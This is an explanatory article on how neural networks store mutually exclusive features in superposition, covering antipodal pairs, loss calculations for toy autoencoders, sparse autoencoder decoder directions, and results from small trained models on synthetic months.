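# How neural networks arrange features that rarely occur together: superposition geometry in toy models and language models

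## Features, superposition and mutual exclusion

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers called activation vectors. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes one vector for each token. The vector's length is the layer's number of dimensions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks from their internal computations, have found that directions in the space of these vectors often have a clear meaning, while single entries seldom do. They therefore describe a network in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this token names a month" or "this text is in French". Their working assumption is that each feature has its own direction.

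A network has far more useful features to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent some of them must overlap. An active feature can then disturb the readout of another feature whose direction overlaps with its own, even when that other feature is absent. If the two directions are opposite, a readout that discards negative values removes this disturbance, and an error remains only when both features are active at the same time. Features that rarely or never occur together are therefore a natural place to look for shared space.

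### Features as directions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the linear representation hypothesis its usual form. Feature i has a direction, the vector wᵢ. If the features of an input have the values x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation vector is the sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … The values may be complicated functions of the input; only the step from values to activation vector is linear. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, state the hypothesis as three claims: each feature has a one-dimensional direction, the directions of the features present add up, and only a small share of all features is active at once.

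The hypothesis does not hold everywhere. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of days and months, which some models represent on circles in two-dimensional planes. Researchers also have no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would devote a neuron. They leaned towards the third without committing to it. The two facts about a feature that matter for the geometry are its direction and the inputs on which it is active.

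Cosine similarity, the usual measure of how two directions relate, is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Two features with a cosine similarity of −1, or very close to it, form an antipodal pair.

A space of m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network stores more than m features, so some of their directions overlap. The space can hold many more than m features because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m. Shi and colleagues caution that a neuron responding to several features does not prove superposition, which depends on whether the features' directions overlap. For example, if a network stores two features along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes of two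 neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features do not overlap.

### The toy model

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model. Elhage and colleagues went around the problem by inventing the features. Their toy model is a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is 0 with probability S, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and reads it out again:

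h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a matrix with m rows and n columns, and its i-th column is the direction wᵢ. The transpose of W reads the features back out. The vector b holds one learned constant, or bias, per feature, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts W and b to make the squared difference between x and x′ small, with more weight on features the experimenters declare important. In one basic experiment, 20 features share 5 dimensions.

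The matrix WᵀW makes the arrangement visible. It has one row and one column per feature. The entries on its diagonal are the squared lengths of the feature directions, near 1 for a feature that the network fully represents and near 0 for one that it drops. Each entry off the diagonal is the dot product wᵢ·wⱼ of two different features, their overlap. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write the readout of a single feature so that the two parts stand apart:

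x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the signal. The sum is the interference, which is the effect that other active features have on the readout of feature i because their directions overlap with its own. For example, two features might have directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5, and no bias. If the first feature has the value 0.8 and the second is absent, the readout of the second is 0.4 instead of 0. With a cosine of −0.5, the sum is −0.4, and the ReLU returns the correct value of 0.

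Interference between features can be helpful. In a toy model that Prieto and colleagues trained on word occurrences in real text, the word "December" adds to the readout of "Christmas", which tends to be correct because the two words often occur together. The effect of an overlap therefore depends on how often the features occur together as well as on the angle between them. In the basic toy model, each feature is active independently with probability 1 − S, so any two are active together with probability (1 − S)². The data contain mutually exclusive features only if the experimenter adds them.

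### Sparse autoencoders

In the toy model W is open to inspection. In a language model it is unknown, and the most common instrument for estimating it is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activation vectors from a small number of active parts. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. With a for an activation vector, an SAE of this kind computes

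z = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which produces the code z. This list is much longer than a, with about 16,000 to about a million entries in the Gemma Scope dictionaries. The function σ sets most entries to zero and makes the rest positive. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each column of W_dec by its entry in z and adds the results to give the reconstruction â.

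Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. Its encoder direction, a row of W_enc, determines when it fires, and its decoder direction, a column of W_dec, is the vector it adds to the reconstruction. Lieberum and colleagues chose the word "latent" to distinguish these learned objects from the language model's own features, which they may not match. Training penalises both the squared error of the reconstruction and the number of non-zero entries in the code. The SAE's L0 is the average number of non-zero entries per token. One Gemma Scope SAE that Li and colleagues studied has 16,000 latents and an L0 of 41, so the average latent fires on about one token in 400. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active on the average token.

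According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation vector is a weighted sum of a few feature directions. A trained SAE approximates the same vector as a weighted sum of a few decoder columns. If both descriptions are good, the columns should lie near the feature directions, which is the reason for treating them as estimates of those directions. Templeton and colleagues do this explicitly, calling the decoder columns, scaled to length 1, "feature directions".

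Encoder directions are a worse guide to overlap than decoder directions, because the encoder has to detect one feature among others that overlap with it. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measured the difference in SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model. When two latents often fired together strongly, their decoder directions were partly aligned, but the encoder direction of one was close to perpendicular to the decoder direction of the other. Looking only at how one latent's encoder responds to the other's contribution would therefore miss the overlap between their decoder directions.

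Decoder directions are estimates, and Shi and colleagues call them candidates because a dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately and still consist of the wrong directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, gives the example of two features that always occur together in the data, which no method that learns from reconstruction alone can reliably separate.

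Because SAE codes cannot be negative, opposite decoder directions are also hard to interpret. Suppose a model stores a single quantity that can be positive or negative, such as how favourable or unfavourable a review is. The SAE needs two latents with opposite decoder directions to represent it, and these would not normally fire on the same token. They look exactly like two mutually exclusive features that the network has packed into one dimension. Training can also push decoder directions away from the features they represent. An antipodal pair in a decoder may therefore come from the network packing two features into one dimension, from the SAE splitting one signed quantity into two latents, or from distortion by the SAE.

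### Co-activation and exclusion

Two features, or two latents, co-activate on an input if both are active on it. Costa and Tolooshams define a pair's co-activation frequency as the probability that both codes are non-zero. They distinguish this from the cosine of the two decoder directions, which is useful because either number can be large while the other is near zero. They describe a pair with a large positive or negative cosine and almost no co-activation as a case of unrealized overlap, since the two latents' contributions to the reconstruction would reinforce or cancel each other if both were active.

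Let feature i be active with probability pᵢ and feature j with probability pⱼ. If the two are independent, they co-activate with probability pᵢpⱼ. They are anti-correlated if they co-activate less often than that, and mutually exclusive if they never co-activate. Mutual exclusion is the extreme case of anti-correlation, but when the features are rare, their correlation coefficient is not close to −1.

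The calculation is short. Write 1 for an active feature and 0 for an inactive one, and let both features have the same probability p. The covariance of the two variables is the probability of co-activation minus p², which for an exclusive pair is −p². Each variable has the variance p(1 − p). The correlation is the ratio of the two:

−p² / (p(1 − p)) = −p / (1 − p)

| Probability p of each feature | Chance of co-activation if independent | Correlation if mutually exclusive |
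|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | −0.010 |
| 0.0025 | 0.000006 | −0.0025 |

If two mutually exclusive features are each active with probability p = 0.5, exactly one is active on every input, and their correlation is −1. At p = 0.01 they still never occur together, but both are inactive on 98% of inputs, which brings the correlation up to about −0.01. This is the lowest value possible for two features this rare. *Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction* (2026), a finance paper that uses the same fact for extreme weather events, proves the lower and upper limits for any two probabilities. When the probabilities are equal, the upper limit is 1 however rare the events are, so the correlation at p = 0.01 can range from about −0.01 to 1. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) concludes that the phi coefficient, the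 statistical name for this correlation between two on/off variables, is not a particularly useful measure of dependence between events.

The phi coefficient is still useful for some purposes. Li and colleagues compared five measures of how latents occur together, and the phi coefficient best matched the geometry of the decoder. But they were looking for groups of latents that fire together, and the coefficient can vary widely when the association is positive. Exclusion requires a different measure, such as the observed co-activation frequency divided by pᵢpⱼ, which is 1 for an independent pair and 0 for an exclusive pair at any p.

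Estimating the ratio takes a lot of data. With p = 0.0025, roughly the average for the dictionary with an L0 of 41, two independent latents fire together about six times in a million tokens. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs. If all pairs were independent and equally rare, about a quarter of a million would never fire together in that sample, just by chance.

### Exclusive on a token, together in a paragraph

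These probabilities depend on what counts as one input. A single token can't be both "January" and "February", but the two words often appear in the same paragraph. Prieto and colleagues used long inputs for their toy model. Each input is a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia, and a word's feature is active if the word appears anywhere in the block. In these data, "January" occurs more often with "February" and "December" than with "August". Li and colleagues counted two latents as occurring together if both fired within the same 256 tokens.

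Counting co-occurrence by block instead of by token can reverse the conclusion about whether two latents are mutually exclusive. A latent that fires at random on one token in 400 appears in nearly half of all blocks of 256 tokens. Two such latents that never fire on the same token will still share many blocks, so a count by block will not reveal their exclusion.

Interference in a language model should be assessed per token, because feature directions are summed within one activation vector and each token has its own. The SAE also reconstructs one vector at a time. Prieto and colleagues' findings about months therefore apply to features that often co-activate, and provide little evidence about months as mutually exclusive tokens. Even on a single token, words are an imperfect stand-in for features. A language model carries information forward from earlier tokens, so on the token "February"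 a feature for the current word may be active together with one for an earlier mention of January. Mutual exclusion can only be established by counting how often the features or latents themselves are active together.

Shi and colleagues expect that pairs of features that pass this test can take opposite directions with little actual interference, because they rarely co-activate. This leaves open what a network gains by letting the directions of such features overlap, and whether real networks arrange them that way.

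## What overlap costs when two features never fire together

The smallest toy model, with two features and one hidden dimension, is enough to calculate what a network gains from overlap. This model can drop one of the features, give both the same direction, or give them opposite directions. Opposite directions cause no error if the features are mutually exclusive, and very little if they are independent and rare. The arithmetic below is original except where a source is named.

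### Two features in one dimension

Let feature 1 have the direction +1 and feature 2 the direction −1, with no bias. The hidden activation is then the single number h = x₁ − x₂, and the readouts are

x₁′ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

x₂′ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

If only feature 1 is active, its readout is exact at every value, and the ReLU sets the negative signal on feature 2 to 0. The same happens with the roles reversed when only feature 2 is active.

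An error appears only when both features are active. With the values 0.8 and 0.3, h is 0.5 and the readouts are 0.5 and 0. Each readout is too low by the smaller value, here 0.3, so the squared error over both features is twice the square of the smaller value. For two independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the square of the smaller one averages 1/6, which makes the expected squared error 1/3. A better decoder could not remove this error, because h contains only the difference between the two values, and 0.6 and 0.1 also give h = 0.5.

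Let each feature be active with probability p. Independent features are active together with probability p², so storing them in opposite directions gives an average loss of p²/3. For mutually exclusive features, the loss is 0. If the network instead drops feature 2 and always outputs 0 for it, the average loss is p/3. A bias that outputs the feature's average value, p/2, lowers this to p/3 − p²/4.

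| Arrangement | Expected squared error | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop one feature, output 0 | p/3 | 0.0167 | 0.00333 |
| Drop one feature, output its average | p/3 − p²/4 | 0.0160 | 0.00331 |
| Opposite directions, independent features | p²/3 | 0.00083 | 0.000033 |
| Opposite directions, exclusive features | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sharing a dimension between two independent features adds only a fraction p of the loss that dropping one of them would add, which is a twentieth at p = 0.05 and a hundredth at p = 0.01. Most of the benefit of sharing therefore comes from sparsity. If the features never fire together, the small remaining loss disappears too.

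*Random Superposition* (Edmonds, 2024) and Shi and colleagues make the same comparison for on/off features, whose value is always 1 when they are active. If two such features point in opposite directions and are both active, they cancel completely and the network misses both. The expected loss is 2p² for opposite directions and p for dropping one feature, so opposite directions are better when p is below 1/2. For features with values spread between 0 and 1, the threshold is 4/7 if the dropped feature's readout is its average.

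The best weights for two independent features can differ somewhat from +1 and −1. Tom McGrath of DeepMind found this by solving the two-feature case exactly, without biases, in a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues. The difference is tiny for rare features. At p = 0.05, the best squared length is about 1.006 instead of 1, which lowers the loss by less than 0.2%. McGrath also found that two important features that are active often enough take nearly the same direction, each with a weight near 1/√2. In the calculation here, that arrangement gives a lower loss than opposite directions once p exceeds about 0.58. Two equally frequent exclusive features can't reach that value, because neither can be active on more than half of all inputs.

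The result carries over to larger toy models. Elhage and colleagues split the loss into separate terms for inputs with zero active features, one, two, and so on. In the one-feature term, negative interference adds no loss because the ReLU sets it to zero. For independent features, this term approximates the loss from interference, and the approximation improves as features become rarer. Within a set of mutually exclusive features, the term is exact because no input contains two of them.

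### Which features should share a dimension

With more features, training also determines which ones share a dimension. For example, a network might represent four features in two dimensions, where A and A′ never fire together, B and B′ never fire together, and the A features are independent of the B features. Each dimension holds one antipodal pair, and the two dimensions are perpendicular, so features in different dimensions do not interfere.

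If A shares a dimension with A′ and B with B′, the total loss is 0. If A shares with B and A′ with B′, the features in each pair are active together with probability p², and the total loss is 2p²/3. Pairing A with B′ and A′ with B gives the same loss. At p = 0.05, either of these last two pairings gives a loss of 0.0017, compared with 0.033 for dropping two of the four features. At p = 0.01, the losses are 0.00007 and 0.0067.

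Choosing which features share a dimension is a matching problem, in which the best arrangement minimises the total probability of co-activation within pairs. We can test the theory by comparing a network's pairs with random ones. Suppose 2m features form m exclusive couples, and a network arranges them in antipodal pairs at random. Each feature then shares a dimension with its exclusive partner with probability 1/(2m − 1), so the expected number of correctly matched couples is m/(2m − 1), or about half a couple, however many features there are. A network that matches many couples must have responded to co-activation or to something correlated with it.

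The prediction is less specific for larger exclusive sets. Twelve features of which only one can be active at a time, such as the names of the months on a single token, can form six antipodal pairs in 10,395 ways, all with zero loss. The calculation therefore predicts that the months can share dimensions, but not which month lies opposite which.

### Why the pressure to overlap can be weak

The advantage of an exclusive partner over an independent one is p²/3, which falls quickly as features become rarer. For two features as rare as the average latent in the dictionary with an L0 of 41, the advantage is about 0.000002, while dropping one of them raises the loss by 0.0008. Training also gives little information about which partner is better, because the two arrangements differ only on inputs where both features are active. For independent features, that is one input in 400 at p = 0.05, one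 in 10,000 at p = 0.01, and one in 160,000 at p = 0.0025. If exclusion shapes the geometry of a real network, the effect should be clearest among frequent features, but it could also appear among features whose errors matter a great deal to the network's task.

Network size may weaken the effect further. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied the same toy model with 10,000 independent and equally important features. Dropping a feature adds a loss roughly proportional to p, which in their formula is p/3 − p²/4 for values spread between 0 and 1. When the network represents every feature, the loss per feature grows approximately as p² and is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions. Below a critical width, the trained networks leave out some features, even though all features are alike. This width grows roughly in proportion to the number of features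 active at once, with a logarithmic correction.

Guo and colleagues distinguish these large networks from small ones with only a few dimensions and a few active features. They find that features in small networks settle into exact shapes such as antipodal pairs, while for large networks they treat the directions almost as if they were random. With far more features than dimensions, the average squared overlap is close to 1/m, so each feature overlaps slightly with nearly all the others. Making one pair of features exclusive therefore removes only one of thousands of small sources of interference. They model features as independent, so large groups of exclusive features might still change the arrangement. But their theory is a reason not to assume that the exact pairs of the two-dimensional case will appear in a layer with thousands of dimensions.

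When the network has ample room, the pressure disappears. Two features on perpendicular axes do not interfere, whether or not they are exclusive. For an exclusive pair with directions of length 1 and no bias, the error is 0 at every angle from 90 to 180 degrees. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, does not favor any of these angles, because the directions have the same length in every case. When Prieto and colleagues gave a toy model with 12 features 12 dimensions, the overlaps disappeared.

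An antipodal pair therefore has an advantage over a perpendicular one only if the network can use the dimension this frees. If the network would otherwise leave some features out, each additional feature it represents reduces the loss by about p/3. The theory allows exclusive features to be perpendicular as well as to overlap. An antipodal pair is weak evidence of exclusion, since independent rare features can also share a dimension with little added loss.

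### Negative and positive overlap

Two features can share a dimension without sharing a direction. If two exclusive features both have the direction +1, the hidden activation is the same whichever is active, so no decoder can tell them apart. With no bias, each active feature produces an equally strong false readout of the other. The resulting loss is 2p/3, twice the loss from dropping one feature. Shrinking both weights to 1/√2 reduces the loss to p/3, the same as dropping one.

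The same problem arises in milder form whenever the cosine c between two directions is positive. With directions of length 1 and no bias, an active feature with value v adds cv to the other feature's readout, and the ReLU does not remove cv because it is positive. The expected squared error over the pair is 2pc²/3, regardless of how often the two features occur together. At p = 0.01, a cosine of only 0.1 gives an expected error of 0.000067, twice that of storing two independent features in exactly opposite directions.

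Negative overlap between two features does harm only when both are active, so it does no harm if they never fire together. Positive overlap is still a problem for such features because it does harm even when only one is active, and they are often active alone.

A negative bias can suppress the false activations. Suppose both directions have the squared length L² and the bias is b. To read an active feature with the value 1 correctly, and to keep its partner at 0, the network needs

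L² + b = 1

cL² + b = 0

The solution is a squared length of L² = 1/(1 − c) and a bias of b = −c/(1 − c), where c is the cosine. With a cosine of 0.5, the squared length is 2 and the bias is −1. This reconstructs on/off features exactly if they never fire together, but it distorts graded values. In this example, a feature with the value v is read out as 2v − 1, so 0.8 comes out as 0.6, and every value below the cosine comes out as 0, as it does for any c.

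Positive overlap can help features that occur together, as with "December" and "Christmas" in the toy model of Prieto and colleagues. The model barely reconstructs Beatles-related words when they occur alone, but in 81% of the validation samples that contain "Beatles", the other words improve its reconstruction of "Beatles". Mutually exclusive features never occur together, so they can't improve each other's reconstruction this way, and positive overlap between them has only drawbacks.

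### How many directions fit without positive overlap

The two-feature calculation also gives a limit on how many exclusive features a tied toy model can store without error. If a feature can take any value between 0 and 1, its readout is correct at every value only if its direction has length 1 and its bias is 0. With zero bias, a single active feature leaves the other readouts at 0 only if its direction has no positive overlap with theirs. The maximum number of such features is therefore the maximum number of directions with no positive overlap between any two.

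Casazza, Tran and Tremain (2019), in *Regular two-distance sets*, prove the two limits that apply here:

- At most 2m directions fit in m dimensions if no overlap is positive.
- At most m + 1 directions fit if every overlap is negative.

Their proof removes one dimension at a time. Take one of the vectors, scale it to length 1 and call it u. From each remaining vector, subtract the part that lies along u. The overlap between two of the remaining vectors x and y changes from x·y to

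x·y − (x·u)(y·u)

If all overlaps are negative at the start, x·u and y·u are both negative and their product is positive, so the new overlap is even more negative. Each step removes one vector and one dimension, and the argument repeats until it reaches the plane, where at most three directions can all be more than 90 degrees apart. If overlaps of 0 are also allowed, the subtraction can turn at most one of the remaining vectors into 0, and only if that vector pointed directly away from u. Each dimension therefore accounts for at most two vectors.

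The proof also implies that 2m directions can avoid positive overlap only if every vector has an exact opposite. Each opposite pair must then be perpendicular to all the other vectors, because a negative overlap with one member of the pair would be a positive overlap with the other. The only possible arrangement of 2m features is therefore a set of perpendicular antipodal pairs, though fewer features can be arranged more freely.

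Shi and colleagues describe three features at angles of 120 degrees in a plane. Each pair has an overlap of −0.5, and the readout is exact at any value when only one feature is active. If all three are active with equal values, their directions add up to 0, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features. Twelve features that never fire together need 11 dimensions if all overlaps are negative, but only 6 if they are arranged as six antipodal pairs.

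A network that stores more than 2m features must accept some positive overlap. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) calculates the consequences in two dimensions. In its data, exactly one feature is active on every input, with a value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table gives the solutions in which all features form a regular polygon. The lengths, the biases and the error for six features come from the paper, and the other entries follow from its formulas.

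| Features in two dimensions | Length of each direction | Bias | Values below this are lost | False readout of each neighbour at value 1 | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.17 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 1.32 | −0.62 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.048 |

Four features form two antipodal pairs and leave no error. With five or six, the directions grow longer, the bias becomes negative, weak values are output as 0, and strong values also produce nonzero outputs for neighbouring features. Storing all six can still be worthwhile, because keeping two antipodal pairs and outputting 0 for the other two features would leave an error of 0.111, more than twice that of the hexagon formed by all six. The limit of 2m applies only to storage without error, so a network may represent more features with some error.

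### Twelve on/off features on a circle

This limit does not apply to on/off features. Twelve mutually exclusive features can sit 30 degrees apart on a circle in two dimensions. The cosine between neighbours is 0.866, and the cosines between all other pairs are smaller. The earlier solution for two features with positive overlap then gives a squared length of 1/(1 − 0.866) = 7.46 and a bias of −6.46. The readout for an active feature is 7.46 − 6.46 = 1. Its neighbours get 7.46 × 0.866 − 6.46 = 0, and features further round the circle get negative values, which the ReLU sets to zero. Two dimensions are therefore enough to represent all twelve features exactly, while antipodal pairs would need six dimensions.

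The construction works for any number of exclusive on/off features. *Sign rank versus VC dimension* (2015) contains the corresponding theorem about sign rank, the smallest rank of any real matrix with a given pattern of plus and minus signs. Each feature's readout must be positive for that feature and negative for every other, so the required pattern is square, with plus on the diagonal and minus everywhere else. For four or more features, this pattern has a sign rank of exactly three, which the construction achieves with two dimensions and a bias.

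*Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* (2023) studies a related case, classifiers that can assign several labels to the same input. With six labels and a three-dimensional output layer, its classifier can produce every combination with one active label, but not every combination with two.

Individual training examples never occur together, because a network processes each one separately. Anthropic's *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* describes memorised cases as a perfect candidate for superposition for this reason. In that study, toy models trained on small datasets stored data points, rather than features, in superposition. Elhage and colleagues make a similar point about the brain, where a group of neurons that represents one target at a time, such as the place an arm is reaching for, can tolerate extreme superposition.

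One weakness of the circle as a model of language-model features is that its weights grow quickly with the number of features. Each feature's squared length is 7.46 with 12 features, 29 with 24 and about 507 with 100, so weight decay works against this arrangement. The squared lengths of 12 features sum to about 90 on the circle, compared with 12 in six antipodal pairs.

It also fails for graded values. An active feature with value v is read out as 7.46v − 6.46, so 0.9 becomes 0.25 and values below about 0.87 become zero. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected squared error is 0.25 per active feature, compared with 0.33 if none of the twelve were represented. A circle with these weights therefore removes only a quarter of the error, while six antipodal pairs remove all of it.

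Finally, the circle works only if its features almost never fire together. Suppose the twelve features are the months in calendar order, and January and March are active on the same input. Their readouts are 4.7 each, but February, which is absent, has the highest readout, at 6.5. When both on/off features in an antipodal pair are active, the network misses both, which is a much smaller error. An antipodal pair is therefore much safer than a circle with these weights where a feature for the current word can be active together with one for an earlier word.

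### What changes if the reader is linear

These results all depend on a ReLU readout, which discards negative values, and on features whose values are never negative. Without the ReLU, when one feature in an antipodal pair has the value v, its partner's readout is −v, and the squared error is as large as if the overlap were positive. For two exclusive features, the expected squared error becomes 2p/3, twice the error from dropping one. Elhage and colleagues show more generally that a linear toy model never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions.

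Shi and colleagues compare ReLU and linear readouts by the share of a feature's variance each recovers. For two independent on/off features in opposite directions, each on with probability p, the ReLU readout recovers 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 95% at p = 0.05 and 99% at p = 0.01. The best linear readout recovers exactly half, however rare the features are. They conclude that a feature may be present even when a linear probe, a linear readout fitted to detect it, scores low.

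Making two features mutually exclusive changes little for a linear readout when both are rare. The best linear readout recovers a share of 1/(2(1 − p)), which is 53% at p = 0.05 and 50.5% at p = 0.01. It reaches 100% only at p = 0.5, where exactly one of the two features is active on every input and the pair amounts to a single binary variable.

Whether the assumption holds in a language model depends on which part of the model uses the features. Elhage and colleagues justify the ReLU by arguing that real networks apply an activation function whenever they compute with their features. A neuron in the next layer can activate for one feature in an antipodal pair and not for the other. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, who replicated several of their experiments, reported that superposition appears under quite different conditions with other activation functions.

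Other steps that read these features are linear, so if one adds some quantity to its output when A is active, it must subtract the same quantity when the opposite feature B is equally active. This is harmless if the two features should have opposite effects, but a problem if they are unrelated.

People who edit activations face the same problem. Steering, for example, changes a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a feature's direction. Suppose features A and B are an antipodal pair with directions of length 1. If neither is active, subtracting A's direction gives the vector that represents B with the value 1. If A is active at 0.8, subtracting 0.8 times its direction removes it, but subtracting the full direction leaves B active at 0.2. If B is already active at 0.7, subtracting A's full direction raises B to 1.7. Removing the whole dimension they share avoids adding B by mistake,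 but deletes B wherever it was active.

A linear readout therefore can't distinguish less of A from more of B. The pair behaves like a single quantity that can be positive or negative. Prieto and colleagues would call this a value-coding feature, meaning a number that a linear readout can recover from the activations. The pair differs from such a quantity only in what the positive and negative values mean and in whether later parts of the network treat them separately.

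## Where small trained networks put exclusive features

The prediction that exclusive features end up in opposite directions comes from small experiments by Elhage and colleagues. Later experiments with more features and more realistic correlations confirm it when there are up to about two features per dimension. Above that ratio, the results are more mixed.

### Two exclusive pairs in two dimensions

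Elhage and colleagues generated exclusive features by dividing them into sets and never activating two members of one set together. With probability S, every feature in a set is 0. Otherwise, one member chosen at random takes a value between 0 and 1, and the others stay at 0. In a set of two with S = 0.9, each feature is active on 5% of inputs.

They trained several toy models with two such sets of two features and two hidden dimensions. The members of each set ended up pointing in opposite directions, the arrangement with zero loss. Four features can form two antipodal pairs in three ways, so a model unaffected by exclusion would still pair the members of each set one time in three. One such result would be weak evidence, but four in a row would happen by chance only about once in 81 attempts. The evidence is a handful of displayed models, not a success rate over many runs.

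A second toy model gave the same result with much more frequent features. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, each feature occurs in about half of the inputs, and the two-dimensional model still stores the exclusive features as antipodal pairs. The paper describes it as a little surprising that such frequent features share dimensions at all. They do because, by the loss calculation, opposite directions cause no error for exclusive features at any frequency.

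Elhage and colleagues also tested correlated features, switching all members of a set on or off together but drawing their values separately. With two sets of two features in two dimensions, the members of each set took perpendicular directions. If the four directions again fill two axes, each feature's opposite must come from the other set, so opposite features are independent. The same square of directions therefore appears in both experiments, and only the feature labels distinguish exclusive opposites from independent ones.

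The two results also affect the loss by different amounts. If each feature is active with probability 0.05, pointing features in opposite directions gives a total loss of 0.033 when the paired features always occur together, as much as dropping two of the four features. The loss is 0.0017 when the paired features are independent and 0 when they are exclusive. Separating correlated features therefore reduces the loss about 19 times as much as pairing exclusive ones, and a network could easily do the first without the second.

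With less room, correlated features move closer together. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent three pairs of correlated features in two dimensions, and the six directions formed a hexagon with the features of each pair next to each other. Six independent features do not form a hexagon. When the features were active on more than about 5% of inputs, some pairs merged, each into a single direction, and above about 25% all three did. A merged pair represents only the sum of its two features, so the network loses the information about which contributed more.

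### Why an antipodal pair does not prove exclusion

To compare arrangements of many features, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of a feature:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is the direction wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. The result is the fraction of a dimension that the feature does not share with other features. It is 1 for a feature that overlaps with no other and 0 for one that the network leaves out. In an antipodal pair, each feature has a dimensionality of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle, each feature has a cosine of −0.5 with each of the other two, so its dimensionality is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. Each feature in a regular pentagon has a dimensionality of 2/5. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that the dimensionalities of all features add up to at most the number of dimensions.

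Dimensionality can't distinguish an antipodal pair from two features with the same direction, such as correlated features that have merged. Each feature gets 1/2 in both cases, because squaring the overlaps removes their sign. Identifying an antipodal pair therefore also requires the sign of the cosine.

Even then, the two features in a pair need not be exclusive. Elhage and colleagues trained models with 30 dimensions on 400 equally important features, and varied how rare the features were. The features were independent, so none excluded any other. Over a wide range of sparsity, the models used an average of close to half a dimension per stored feature. At that level, 30 dimensions hold about 60 features in antipodal pairs, and the network leaves out the other 340.

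The same happened in a smaller model with five features of different importance in two dimensions. When each feature was inactive on 80% of inputs, training produced two antipodal pairs and dropped the least important feature. When each was inactive on 90%, all five features formed a pentagon. Antipodal pairs of independent features are therefore typical of moderate sparsity, and other shapes can replace them as the features become rarer.

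How exactly two features oppose each other does not help to identify exclusion either, because independent features in these models also settle into exact opposites. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports cosines of −0.9998 and −0.9999 for two pairs in a trained toy model, but values this close to −1 reflect how well training has converged. Evidence of exclusion has to come from which features are paired as opposites.

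Training can also stop short of the best arrangement. Elhage and colleagues found that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, had trouble moving between shapes in two dimensions, so they fitted each model several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. Developers of large language models can't choose the best of many complete training runs, so a mismatch between geometry and co-activation in such a model would not refute the argument based on loss.

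### Twelve features on a cycle

Prieto and colleagues tested a less extreme form of exclusion with 12 on/off features, which they call synthetic months. To create an input, they pick a point on a circle close to one of the 12 months. Each month is then active with a probability that depends on the angle α between it and this point:

1 / (1 + e^−(β cos α + b))

With the paper's default settings, β = 5 and b = −2, a month at the chosen point is active 95% of the time, and a month on the opposite side is active 0.1% of the time. On average, about four of the 12 months are active. The table gives the co-activation rates, calculated from the formula without the paper's small random shift to the angle.

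| Steps apart on the cycle | Inputs with both features active | Ratio to chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 19% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 12% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.5% | 0.04 |

Features six steps apart are nearly mutually exclusive, while neighbours occur together twice as often as expected by chance. This gives a reason to put features six steps apart in opposite directions and neighbours side by side.

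Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders with and without a ReLU on these data and varied the number of hidden dimensions. The linear autoencoder always projects the features onto the directions in which the data vary most, and its weights reflect the cycle. The ReLU autoencoder does almost the same with fewer than 6 dimensions. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it arranges anti-correlated features in antipodal pairs instead of in a circle. As the number of dimensions approaches 12, the feature directions become perpendicular.

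The change at 6 dimensions coincides with the limit derived earlier. At most 2m directions fit in m dimensions without positive overlap, so 12 features need at least 6 dimensions. With fewer dimensions, some features must overlap positively, and in the trained network these are features that often occur together. The match suggests that the limit explains the change but doesn't prove it, because the limit is strict only for exclusive features with graded values, and these features are on/off and often active together.

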